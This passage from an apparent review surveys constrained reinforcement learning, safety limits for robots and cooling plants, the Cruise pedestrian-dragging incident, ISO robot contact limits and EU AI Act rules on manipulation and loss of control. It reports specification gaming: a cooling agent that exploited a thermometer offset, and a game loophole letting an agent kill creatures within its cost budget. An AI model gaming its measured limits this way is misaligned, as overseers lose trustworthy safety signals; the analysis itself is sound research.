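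These results also make it less certain how much of the reward lost in 2019 was due to the safety constraints. PPO has a setting, unrelated to cost, that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods on the box-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Ray and colleagues had tuned their settings by hand and warned that better performance might be possible. They had also trained only three agents per environment. In CRAX, the uncertainty in a task's average score was about 40 per cent either side with three repetitions and 22 per cent with five.

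A method that meets the limit at the end of training may have exceeded it earlier. On the task in which a humanoid must walk without speeding, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and the damped multiplier method all exceeded the limit during training and met it by the end. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. FOCOPS never exceeded the limit on this task, but its humanoid barely learned to walk, much like Doggo.

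When the agents had to learn from camera images, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, with or without a constraint. On the other three, the constrained methods lost reward without reliably meeting the limit. All the experiments used a limit on the average total cost, so they don't show how well these methods would prevent rare but very bad episodes.

### Constraints as Terminations

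Walking robots need simultaneous limits on every joint and foot. Lagrangian methods become cumbersome with so many constraints, because each one usually needs its own multiplier and its own neural network to predict future costs. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler method called Constraints as Terminations. When an agent breaks a limit, it gets only part of the reward it would otherwise earn from then on.

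For each time step of practice, the algorithm does the following:

1. It measures how far each quantity is above its limit, counting anything below the limit as zero.
2. It divides this excess by the largest excess seen recently for the same constraint, and caps the result at 1.
3. It multiplies the result by a maximum probability that the designer has chosen for that constraint.
4. It takes the highest of these numbers, over all the constraints, as the termination probability.
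5. It reduces the reward for that step, and for every later step, by that proportion.

In symbols, the termination probability δ at time t and the weight w on the reward at that time are

$$\delta_t=\max_i\; p_i\,\min\!\Big(\frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\Big),\qquad w_t=\gamma^{t}\prod_{k=0}^{t}(1-\delta_k).$$

Here c⁺ is the excess over the limit, c^max is a running estimate of the largest excess, and p is the maximum probability. The factor γ, slightly below 1, is the usual discount on later rewards.

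Suppose a joint's torque is 5 units over its limit, the largest recent excess is 20, and the maximum probability is 0.25. The termination probability is then 0.25 × 5/20 = 0.0625. One such step leaves the agent with 93.75 per cent of its later reward. Ten such steps leave it with 0.9375¹⁰, or about 52 per cent, before the ordinary discount is applied.

Despite the name, the simulation continues when the robot breaks a limit and only the weight on the reward changes, so the robot can still learn how to recover. Because the weight falls further the more the robot exceeds the limit, the robot also benefits from reducing a violation it can't yet avoid.

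The running estimate makes the method stricter as the robot improves. If the largest recent excess falls from 20 to 10, an excess of 5 units now gives a termination probability of 0.125, and ten such steps leave 26 per cent of the later reward. A Lagrange multiplier also rises during training, but it stops rising once the average cost falls to the limit. Constraints as Terminations reduces the agent's expected reward for every step over the limit, whatever the average cost.

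Chane-Sane and colleagues distinguish between hard and soft constraints. Hard constraints have a maximum probability of 1 and cover hitting the ground with the knees or body and landing too heavily on a foot. Nearly all the others are soft, with a maximum that rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. At 0.05, ten steps of the torque violation above would still leave 88 per cent of the later reward, so an inexperienced robot has room to experiment.

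That leniency was essential. In simulation, Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot called Solo-12 under more than 60 constraint terms. When they made every constraint hard, the robot learned nothing and earned a reward of zero. An earlier method that cuts off all later reward at any violation also scored zero, possibly because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit and so never gets useful feedback. With the mixture of hard and soft constraints, the robot earned 683 and had at least one joint over its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A version of P3O earned 593 and was over the limit 8 per cent of the time. They then ran their policies on the physical robot.

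### A robot on a simulated Moon

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) used the method to train a four-legged robot with an arm on its back to walk across rough ground in lunar gravity and bring its gripper to a given position and angle. Nobody on the Moon can pick up a robot that has fallen over, so the researchers imposed hard constraints against falling, heavy footfalls and contact by any part of the robot except its feet. Seven soft constraints cover the legs and the speed of the body.

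The researchers also trained a policy without the soft constraints to find out what those constraints contributed. They ran each policy for 5,000 ten-second episodes on easy terrain and recorded the share of time it broke each limit.

| Soft constraint | Limit | All constraints | No soft constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 35 N·m | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Hip and thigh torque | 23.5 N·m | 0.003% | 0.003% |
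| Joint speed | 30 rad/s | 0% | 4.89% |
| Joint deviation from normal posture | 0.4 rad | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed | 0.25 m/s | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Sideways force on a foot | 4 times the vertical force | 0% | 3.42% |
| Slipping of a loaded foot | 0.2 m/s | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The knee result is the clearest evidence here that a constraint can control a measurable hazard. The robot did its task about as well with or without the soft constraints, but without them it overloaded its knees for more than a second in every ten. The knee constraint almost eliminated the overloading. The hip and thigh limit made no difference because the robot did not need that much torque in those joints.

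Removing one constraint at a time mostly affected the quantity that constraint limited. Without the posture constraint, the robot's joints were too far from their normal positions 52.91 per cent of the time, but its torques stayed low. Designers can therefore change one limit without adjusting the others, but they can't rely on the other constraints to make up for a limit they leave out.

The policy trained with all the constraints never violated a hard constraint in the 5,000 episodes. If the episodes are independent, this is strong evidence that the true violation rate is below about one episode in 1,700, at least on easy simulated ground. The result doesn't show how much the hard constraints helped, because every policy in the comparison had them.

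Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues warn that soft constraints are strong preferences and "not guarantees" of safety, since a robot will break one slightly whenever the extra reward outweighs the small loss of future reward. They describe a hard constraint as one where any violation removes all later reward. Taken literally, their formula does this only when the excess over the limit reaches its recent maximum. A yes-or-no event such as a collision always meets that condition once the estimate of the maximum has settled, but a footfall only slightly over the force limit would remove only a small part of the robot's later reward. The researchers also note that the share of time over a limit doesn't show how far over it the robot went.

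They also found a flaw in how the method interacts with ordinary penalties. Suppose the reward includes a penalty of 2 for wasting power. If the robot breaks a constraint and the termination probability is 0.25, the algorithm shrinks the penalty to 1.5 along with the rest of the reward. At a probability of 1, the penalty disappears. High torque both wastes power and breaks the torque limit, so the penalty for wasting power shrinks when the robot breaks that limit. The remedy is to reward low power use instead of penalising high power use, so that breaking a constraint can only lower the score.

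### What an exact cost leaves untested

Because the simulator supplies an exact cost, these experiments test only enforcement, not specification (whether the cost and the limit capture what people want).

The tasks contain small examples of the difference. The easier version of Safety Gym's travelling task includes one vase that the robot may hit at no cost. In CRAX, a box that the robot pushes can pass through hazards at no cost, because only the robot's own contact counts. Both choices are sensible for testing training methods, but a robot that broke the vase every time could still have a perfect safety score.

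The limits also come mostly from the needs of research. CRAX sets its speed limits at 100, 75 and 50 per cent of the speed that an unconstrained robot reaches, or 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 metres per second for the humanoid. Tomilin and colleagues chose the standard limits in HASARD to make the tasks hard but leave some margin for error. Neither set of limits is based on the speed at which a humanoid would injure someone or on an acceptable number of bystander deaths.

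A cost limit can also permit behavior that its designer would not want. In one HASARD task, the agent shoots explosive barrels among neutral creatures, some of which carry better weapons than its own. Each creature killed adds 1 to the cost. Tomilin and colleagues point out that an agent could deliberately kill creatures and use their weapons to destroy more barrels. This would satisfy the constraint as long as the total cost stayed within the limit.

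The lunar robot's speeding shows how a specification can contradict itself. The researchers asked the robot to reach targets up to 2.5 metres away within ten seconds, and limited its speed to 0.25 metres per second. To reach the farthest targets in time without speeding, it had to travel at exactly the limit for the full ten seconds. It exceeded the limit 11.58 per cent of the time. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues regard this as the intended behaviour of a soft constraint, which allows the robot to exceed the limit when it would otherwise fail the task. The people running the mission, rather than a training algorithm, must decide whether completing the task justifies doing so.

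Testing a specification requires a second measurement that plays no part in training. Ray and colleagues mention a 2017 set of simple grid-based tasks by Leike and others, in which the agent learns from a visible reward and researchers judge it by a hidden score that also reflects safety. Safety Gym could serve the same purpose. Ray and colleagues recommended using it to study agents that learn safety requirements from human preferences. The agent would train on a cost learned from people's judgments, and researchers could use the simulator's exact cost to find harms those judgments had missed, but only those a programmer had already thought to include.

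## Cooling plants, walking robots and cars in the field

A real building or robot, unlike a simulator, can detect hazards only through sensors, which can drift, stick or fail. Its owner also can't let an agent break a limit thousands of times while it learns. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane faced both problems when they used a learning agent to control cooling at two sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is an unusually frank account of what happened.

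### Two chiller plants

A chiller plant cools the water that carries heat out of a large building. Chillers work like refrigerators, pumps circulate the water, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Normally, a controller follows fixed rules, written by engineers, for which machines to run and at what temperatures. The two trials took place at a university, where the plant cooled several buildings, and in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

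Every five minutes, the agent received 50 readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. It then chose 12 settings, including the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps and towers to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

The agent had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 limits on sensor readings. Software can guarantee the limits on settings, because the agent chooses the settings itself. A limit on a reading, such as keeping the supply water at or below 45°F, depends partly on the weather and on how many people are in the building. The agent therefore had to predict the readings, and it made each decision as follows:

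1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that respected all the limits on settings.
2. Ten neural networks predicted what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes: how much energy the plant would use, and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 readings would reach.
3. It discarded every combination that the networks predicted would break a limit, allowing a margin equal to the standard deviation of their predictions (a measure of how much they disagreed).
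4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for disagreement. Five per cent of the time, it tried another promising combination in order to learn more.

Suppose the limit is 45°F and the networks' average prediction is 44.6°F. With a standard deviation of 0.3°F, the cautious estimate is 44.9°F and the combination stays on the list. With a standard deviation of 0.6°F, the estimate is 45.2°F and the agent discards the combination. The agent therefore keeps further from the limit when its predictions are less certain.

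This method applies the limits when the agent makes a decision, rather than through a Lagrange multiplier learned in training. Because the networks predict the readings themselves, an engineer can change a limit without retraining them.

Luo and colleagues did not use penalties because they found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" for small violations, which the building managers could tolerate. They also found it impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within a limit. Their method keeps readings within the limits only if the predictions are correct.

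The agent and the conventional controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The comparison excluded the first two hours after each switch and matched hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand, so the savings would probably be larger at an average plant. The agent saved less in hot weather and under heavy loads, possibly because equipment running near full capacity leaves the agent few choices.

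Luo and colleagues show compliance with each limit for one trial. In that trial, the agent kept readings within the limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. So the agent saved energy without a clear loss of safety, but it still violated limits at times. Some limits were too tight for either controller to meet.

The building's own control system also checked each of the agent's actions and could change it before passing it to the equipment. The conventional controller took over automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permissible action. Staff at either company could switch the agent off, and Trane had to switch it back on by hand.

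The researchers used handwritten rules instead of the networks to decide how many chillers to run, because a chiller must not turn on and off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

### Limits that nobody had written down

Temperature and water flow are easy to measure, but the researchers found it very hard to specify the limits. Building managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. One of the resulting temperature limits was a formula with six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the managers.

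Some limits conflicted and left the agent with no permissible action. Others were needlessly strict, which the researchers discovered when the conventional controller took actions that the agent was not allowed to take. They worked with Trane to relax these limits.

Both kinds of mistake are fairly easy to notice, because an agent with too many limits either stops or wastes energy. A missing limit is harder to notice, because the agent keeps running and may even save more energy. Someone has to see the result and recognise that it is unacceptable, which the managers could do for a cooling plant.

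The sensors caused other problems. Some got stuck on one value, some gave readings that jumped suddenly, and some used different units from the limits. Thermometer readings also drifted over time. In one case, the thermometer in a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the reading on the main pipe to exactly 45°F.

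Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, because warmer water saves energy and the reading stayed within the limit. But the agent had learned only how the two thermometers differed, not which was right. If the thermometer on the main pipe had been reading 2°F too low, the agent would have behaved the same way. It would have saved energy by running the water 2°F above the limit, without tampering with the sensor.

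The conventional controller had made much the same choices day after day, so networks trained on its records often learned to predict from the weather and the load alone, without using the settings. These networks predicted past data accurately, but they couldn't be used to work out which of 100,000 combinations of settings would break a limit.

The researchers found the fault by testing the networks against engineering knowledge. For example, switching from two chillers to one at a low load should reduce the predicted energy use. They partly fixed it by giving each network only the most relevant inputs. They also trained the networks only on the agent's own records, although they had about ten times as much data from the conventional controller.

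### Learned cooling control in 2026

The Trane agent grew out of an AI system for cooling Google's own data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes that earlier system. In 2016 it only made recommendations, which operators carried out. By 2018 it controlled the cooling directly, and its efficiency gain rose from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months. Google kept it within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and operators could take back control at any time.

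Meta instead trained its agent in a physics simulator, so that mistakes during learning could not overheat any servers. In a pilot that began in 2021, the agent set the airflow at one data-centre region. It cut supply-fan energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent, and temperatures never went outside the specified range, according to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). The company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, according to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). Most of its newest data centres for AI use liquid cooling.

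A trial in China casts some doubt on whether separate cost constraints are necessary. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on past records from a commercial data centre and ran it there for over 2,000 hours in 2024. The operator first let it control four of a room's cooling units, then six, then all ten or eleven. The energy used by the cooling units, relative to that used by the servers, fell by 14 to 21 per cent. The researchers observed no violation of the 25°C limit on the air supplied to the servers.

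They put the limit into the reward as a penalty. For each temperature sensor, the agent lost a fixed weight times

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,T-\rho}\big),$$

where T is the temperature and ρ is the limit. Before weighting, this is 0.007 at five degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 5.007 at five degrees above it. The penalty thus starts to rise before the temperature reaches the limit. On a small test installation with 22 servers, multiplying the weight by five or ten made little difference to energy use, and the temperature stayed within the limit each time.

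Roy and colleagues, by contrast, found no workable combination of penalties for their game character once it had to meet three requirements. The difference probably arose because the goals in the data centre hardly conflicted. Zhan and colleagues found that their agent kept the air well below 25°C while saving energy, and a limit needs little enforcement when the agent has no reason to approach it. When they set a stricter limit of 22°C on the test installation, two other learning methods used little energy but controlled temperature poorly.

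Most of the research has not been tested on real equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of control methods for cooling, scheduling and related tasks. Eighteen tested their methods only in simulation or on recorded data, two used a test installation or field deployment, and three reported results from a working data centre. The review classified the studies from their abstracts, and it notes that companies publish little of what they do, so these methods may be more widely used than the published studies show.

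The reported savings are also a poor predictor of savings at other sites (Uptime Institute, *AI cooling optimization*, 2026). Other companies are still at the trial stage. NTT Data and the air-conditioning manufacturer Daikin planned to start a joint trial in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

### Tuning a walking robot in physical units

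The reward in the Chinese data centre had only four weighted terms. Rewards for walking robots often have more than ten, and engineers can spend months adjusting the weights, according to *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023). Weights that suit one robot may not suit another. A heavier robot, for example, uses more torque for the same movement.

Kim and colleagues, at KAIST in South Korea, kept only three reward terms: following the commanded speed and direction, using little torque, and moving smoothly. They turned the other requirements into constraints. Some limit how often something happens, such as a joint exceeding its rated torque or the robot's body touching the ground. The rest limit an average, such as the average speed at which a foot slides while on the ground.

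Engineers can set such limits directly. The permitted range for each joint is often in a file that describes the robot. An engineer who wants the robot to lift its feet ten centimetres can enter 0.1 metres. By contrast, the right weight for a foot-height reward depends on all the other weights. To move to a new robot, the researchers scaled the torque weight by the robot's mass, then adjusted that one weight by watching how the robot moved. They report good results with six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, in simulation and on real machines.

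Some of these constraints have little to do with safety. One requires each foot to touch the ground at roughly the times the engineer planned, so that the robot trots or bounds. As with Roy and colleagues' game character, constraints were a useful general way to describe the desired behaviour.

To enforce the limits, Kim and colleagues used a logarithmic barrier instead of a Lagrange multiplier. Using the earlier notation, with a cost C and limit d for each constraint k, the agent maximises

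$$R(\pi)+\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k}\log\!\big(d_k-C_k(\pi)\big),$$

where t sets how steep the barrier is. As a cost approaches its limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so training steers the robot away before it reaches the limit. The formula has no value for a robot that is already over a limit, as an untrained robot usually is. The algorithm therefore starts with a temporary limit slightly above the robot's current cost. If the real limit is 10 and the margin is 1, a robot with a cost of 50 gets a temporary limit of 51. When its cost falls to 40, the temporary limit falls to 41, and so on down to 10.

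Kim and colleagues enforce these constraints only in simulation, on a "teacher" policy that never runs on the real robot. The teacher receives information that only the simulator can supply, such as ground friction and each foot's height above the ground. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only the robot's own sensors. The student controls the real robot, and the constraints affect the student only through the teacher's example.

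A real robot can measure its joint angles and speeds, so engineers can check outdoors whether it stays within the limits on them. It can't directly measure how high its feet are above rough ground. If it crosses a hillside without falling, that shows it has learned to walk well, but not how often it broke the limit on foot height.

Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) also transferred a constrained policy from simulation to hardware in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion Applied to the Bolt Robot*. They used Constraints as Terminations to train Bolt, an armless two-legged robot with points for feet. Such a robot has to balance constantly, so a small difference between the simulator and the real machine can make it fall.

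### A collision that a car misread

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. According to their report, published in January 2024, the car detected the impact but wrongly classified it as a side collision. Its software was designed to pull the car over after some minor collisions to avoid blocking traffic, and it treated this as one of them. The software had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were still in view of a camera on the side of the car.

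Engineers had designed the pull-over manoeuvre, and the software carried it out as designed after misclassifying what had happened, so this was not a failure of a trained cost constraint. But a cost constraint would have depended on the same classification. If the designers had added a cost of 1 for every moment that the car moved with a person underneath it, the software would still have calculated a cost of zero while the car dragged her, because it had not identified a person there.

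Driving over a person is one of the easiest hazards to define, and nobody disputes that the limit should be zero. The car's cameras and other sensors responded to the event, but its software misinterpreted their signals in a situation that the designers had not foreseen. Measuring a hazard requires both sensors that respond to it and software that interprets their signals correctly.

One such failure is little evidence of how often robotaxis cause harm. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, studied the record of Waymo, another robotaxi company, up to January 2025. They estimated that its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo's own researchers carried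 out the study. It measures how the whole car performs, including its sensors and handwritten safeguards, so it can't show how well any one training method works.

### How much a clean record shows

A system that has run without an accident may just not have run long enough to have one. If it completes n independent hours without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n per hour. For the 2,000 hours in the Chinese data centre, that limit is one failure in about 670 hours, or about 13 in a year of continuous operation. The real uncertainty is larger because the hours were not independent. They came from two rooms in one building, and a fault that appears only in a heatwave or after a power cut might never have had a chance to occur.

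The Trane agent ran for even less time, about a month and a half at each site, because it alternated with the conventional controller. That was long enough to measure energy use, which the plant records every five minutes, but not the rate of a failure that happens once in several years.

Traffic in the United States causes a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would therefore have to drive nearly 300 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that its death rate is below average. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a difference in injury rates can show up within 56.7 million miles.

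Backups make the record harder to interpret, because a good month at a chiller plant is evidence about the agent combined with the building's checks, the handwritten rules and the conventional controller that can take over. An operator who plans to keep all these protections only needs to know that the combination works. But the record is weak evidence for running the agent without them.

Researchers could measure how much each protection contributes by removing one at a time, as Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues did with the constraints on their simulated lunar robot. Luo and colleagues could not do this for their additions to the agent. Weather, loads and equipment kept changing, so each version would have needed its own long run. Safety checks would be even harder to test this way, because few building owners would agree to switch them off for an experiment.

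Backups also work better in some settings than in others. A chiller plant can go back to its old controller at almost any time, and the worst likely result is a higher electricity bill. A car in traffic, however, has no action that is safe in every situation. Pulling over, one of Cruise's backups, would have been reasonable if nobody had been under the car.

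## Which harms have a numerical limit in standards and law

The managers of the two chiller plants had never written down all their limits, but a factory that wants to put a robot arm beside a worker can look up how hard the robot may press on each part of the body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published these limits in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share space with people.

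### Force and pressure on the body

*Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), lists the values that ISO adopted. The table gives some of them, which apply when the robot traps a body part and keeps pressing.

| Body region | Force (N) | Pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 |
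| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 |

One newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams, so the limit for the face is about the weight of 6.6 kilograms. A robot has to meet both limits. The pressure limit protects the skin from edges and corners, and the force limit protects deeper tissue from padded parts that spread the load. If the robot only bumps into someone who is free to recoil, both limits double, except for the head. DGUV wants designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot can't touch anyone's head.

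The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, which DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) summarises. The researchers pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against 29 points on the bodies of 100 people, three times at each point. They increased the load steadily until the participant pressed a button to signal pain. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so three quarters of the participants had begun to feel pain at or below it. A robot that stays within the limit can therefore still hurt people slightly.

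The force limits have a weaker basis, a review of 180 publications. They aim to keep any injury below the lowest grade on a scale that accident researchers use. The doubling for brief impacts also comes from earlier publications. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, objects that nobody verified the existing limits on human subjects. This criticism is fair for the force limits, but not for the pressure limits from Mainz. The institute has since tested more than 100 people with impacts and pinching loads, and has proposed new limits for both.

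KAN (2014), a German commission on workplace safety and standards, questioned using pain as a criterion. It wanted standards to classify severity by the mechanical load that causes the pain. But it reported that researchers had found no physical quantity that could give useful limits for every kind of load and every part of the body.

### From a pain threshold to a speed limit

By the time a robot's sensors register a blow, the blow has already landed. Designers therefore convert the force limit into a speed limit that the robot must respect before any contact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out the calculation. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, and the tissue between them as a spring. The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses are moving at the same speed. The kinetic energy lost by then equals the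 energy stored in the spring:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}\,v^2=\frac{F^2}{2k}.$$

Here m_R is the effective mass of the robot, m_H is that of the body part, v is the robot's speed before contact, k is the stiffness of the tissue and F is the peak force. Setting F to its limit gives the highest permissible speed:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}}.$$

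If a robot could hit a worker's forearm, ISO/TS 15066 limits the force of a brief impact to 320 newtons. It gives the forearm a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 2 kilograms. It estimates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. A robot with a 20-kilogram arm carrying 2 kilograms therefore has an effective mass of 12 kilograms, and its speed limit is about 1.2 metres per second.

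If the forearm is resting against a table, it can't recoil, so its effective mass is practically infinite, and the same force limit allows only 0.46 metres per second. With the stricter limit for trapped body parts, 160 N, the permitted speed falls to 0.23 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 changes the force limit for such cases but not the masses in the calculation, and they recommend changing both. They add that the rule for the robot's mass is often too cautious, but in some postures it underestimates the mass and so permits a dangerous speed.

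An engineer could use the resulting speed as the limit in a cost constraint. The limit's accuracy depends on correct assumptions about which body part the robot will hit and whether that part can move away.

### What the 2025 edition took over

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The second part of its 2025 edition incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2025, introduction). According to Zanella and colleagues, the force and pressure limits did not change.

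The table of force and pressure limits is in an "informative" annex, which gives guidance and sets no requirements. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the old and new texts clause by clause and shows that companies must now measure forces and pressures when they rely on limiting them. The formula for keeping a safe distance between robot and worker is also binding. Because the main text refers to the annex, Hartmann and colleagues expect the limits to count for more than before when a company has to show that its robot complies.

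The first part of the new edition also defines a class of robots that are too weak to do much harm. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a top speed of at most 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of at most 50 N. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain that the robot must be physically unable to exceed these values. A force of 50 N is below the force limit for every part of the body. Over the smallest contact area the standard considers, half a square centimetre, it produces 100 N/cm², which is also below every pressure limit. In return, the manufacturer may use less reliable safety functions. A learning agent controlling such a robot could not exceed the force limit even if its training had failed.

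Experts don't agree on all of these numbers, even though any workshop can measure the pressure. Another ISO committee has drafted a report on contact between people and machinery in general. The draft, ISO (2025), allows a machine to press on a trapped body part with at most 54 N/cm², and no more than once a day for the same person. In the robot table, every limit from the shoulders down is at least 120 N/cm², more than twice as high. ISO sent the draft back to the committee after a vote in 2025.

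### Children, sharp tools and falling humanoids

The robot limits apply to working adults in places closed to the public. ISO excludes consumer products, healthcare and service robots that the public can approach. The Mainz participants were also adults, so the table has no values for a child's hand. ISO is revising a separate service-robot standard, which takes physical contact into account. In another draft, ISO notes that people of any age or ability may use such robots.

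Sharp tools reach a pressure limit at a low force because pressure is force divided by area. The limit for the back of the hand is about 200 N/cm². A blunt part pressing on one square centimetre reaches it at 200 N, but an edge pressing on a tenth of a square centimetre reaches it at 20 N. For a blade, the permitted force would be so small that the robot could hardly work. The draft report on machinery excludes sharp surfaces, contact above the shoulders, and injuries from a fall after contact.

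A humanoid can hurt someone by falling on them. The usual way to make a robot arm safe is to stop it and cut the power, but a robot that balances actively may fall over without power. When engineers proposed a standard for such machines, ISO had none published or in development, and ISO 10218 did not cover the risks of a robot moving around. ISO has since produced a committee draft for industrial robots that balance themselves, including legged ones.

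*The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation by Prather from the standards body ASTM, lists three risks that current standards overlook: unstable balance, untrained users and emotional influence. Engineers can measure the force of a fall and may eventually agree on a limit. Emotional influence is an open-ended harm, and lawmakers have described such harms in words instead of setting a numerical limit.

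### How European law treats manipulation and loss of control

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans certain kinds of manipulation. The ban has applied since February 2025. To show that a company has broken it, a regulator has to establish roughly the following:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
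3. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban uses the terms "materially", "appreciably", "significant" and "reasonably likely" where a robot standard would try to give a number. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban list factors for regulators to consider, such as how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but give no formula for combining them. The Act does set a maximum penalty of 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

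Unlike a list of measurements, wording of this kind can cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social situation, so it protects children, whom the robot limits leave out. The disadvantage for a designer is that a training algorithm can't compute "significant harm". A court may be able to recognise it a year later, from evidence about what the system did and what its victims lost.

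By contrast, the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists risks that signatories must always assess, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies that develop the most advanced models can sign the code to show that they are meeting their obligations. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour, for example in large populations or among powerful decision-makers. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

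For each of these risks, the company defines tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the current model has not reached. The company tests the model, estimates the risk, allows a safety margin and decides whether the result is acceptable. It must explain its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

| Harm | Evidence | Limit | Who sets or applies it |
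|---|---|---|---|
| A robot traps a hand | Force and pressure readings | 140 N and 190–300 N/cm² | ISO's experts set it |
| Manipulation banned by the Act | Techniques used, decisions affected, losses | "Significant harm" | Regulators and courts apply it |
| Harmful manipulation or loss of control under the code | Model tests and risk estimates | Tiers of capability | The company sets it and the AI Office reviews it |

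The code thus requires measurement but does not set the limit, so two companies could draw their tiers at different points and both comply. The tiers also describe what a model can do, such as change people's minds in an experiment, not how much it harms its users. A company could train a model to stay below a tier on a particular test, but this would protect people only to the extent that the test predicts the model's behaviour elsewhere.

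### A limit on computation

The AI Act contains a numerical threshold as definite as a torque limit. As adopted, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

A developer can estimate this figure before training begins. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the threshold.

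Training compute meets two of the four conditions for a measurable hazard very well, because the limit is written into law and compute is measured before the model can harm anyone. It meets the other two poorly. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can carry very different risks if one translates technical manuals and the other acts as a companion for lonely teenagers, and a small model built to deceive people stays well below the threshold. A developer can also reduce the compute used without reducing the danger by using, for instance, better data or a more efficient training method.

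The lawmakers allowed for some of this. A company can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk, using criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users, and can change the threshold as technology advances. A company may legally exceed the threshold, but it must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A rough number available early is a reasonable way to decide which models deserve an expensive examination, provided that larger models tend to be more capable.

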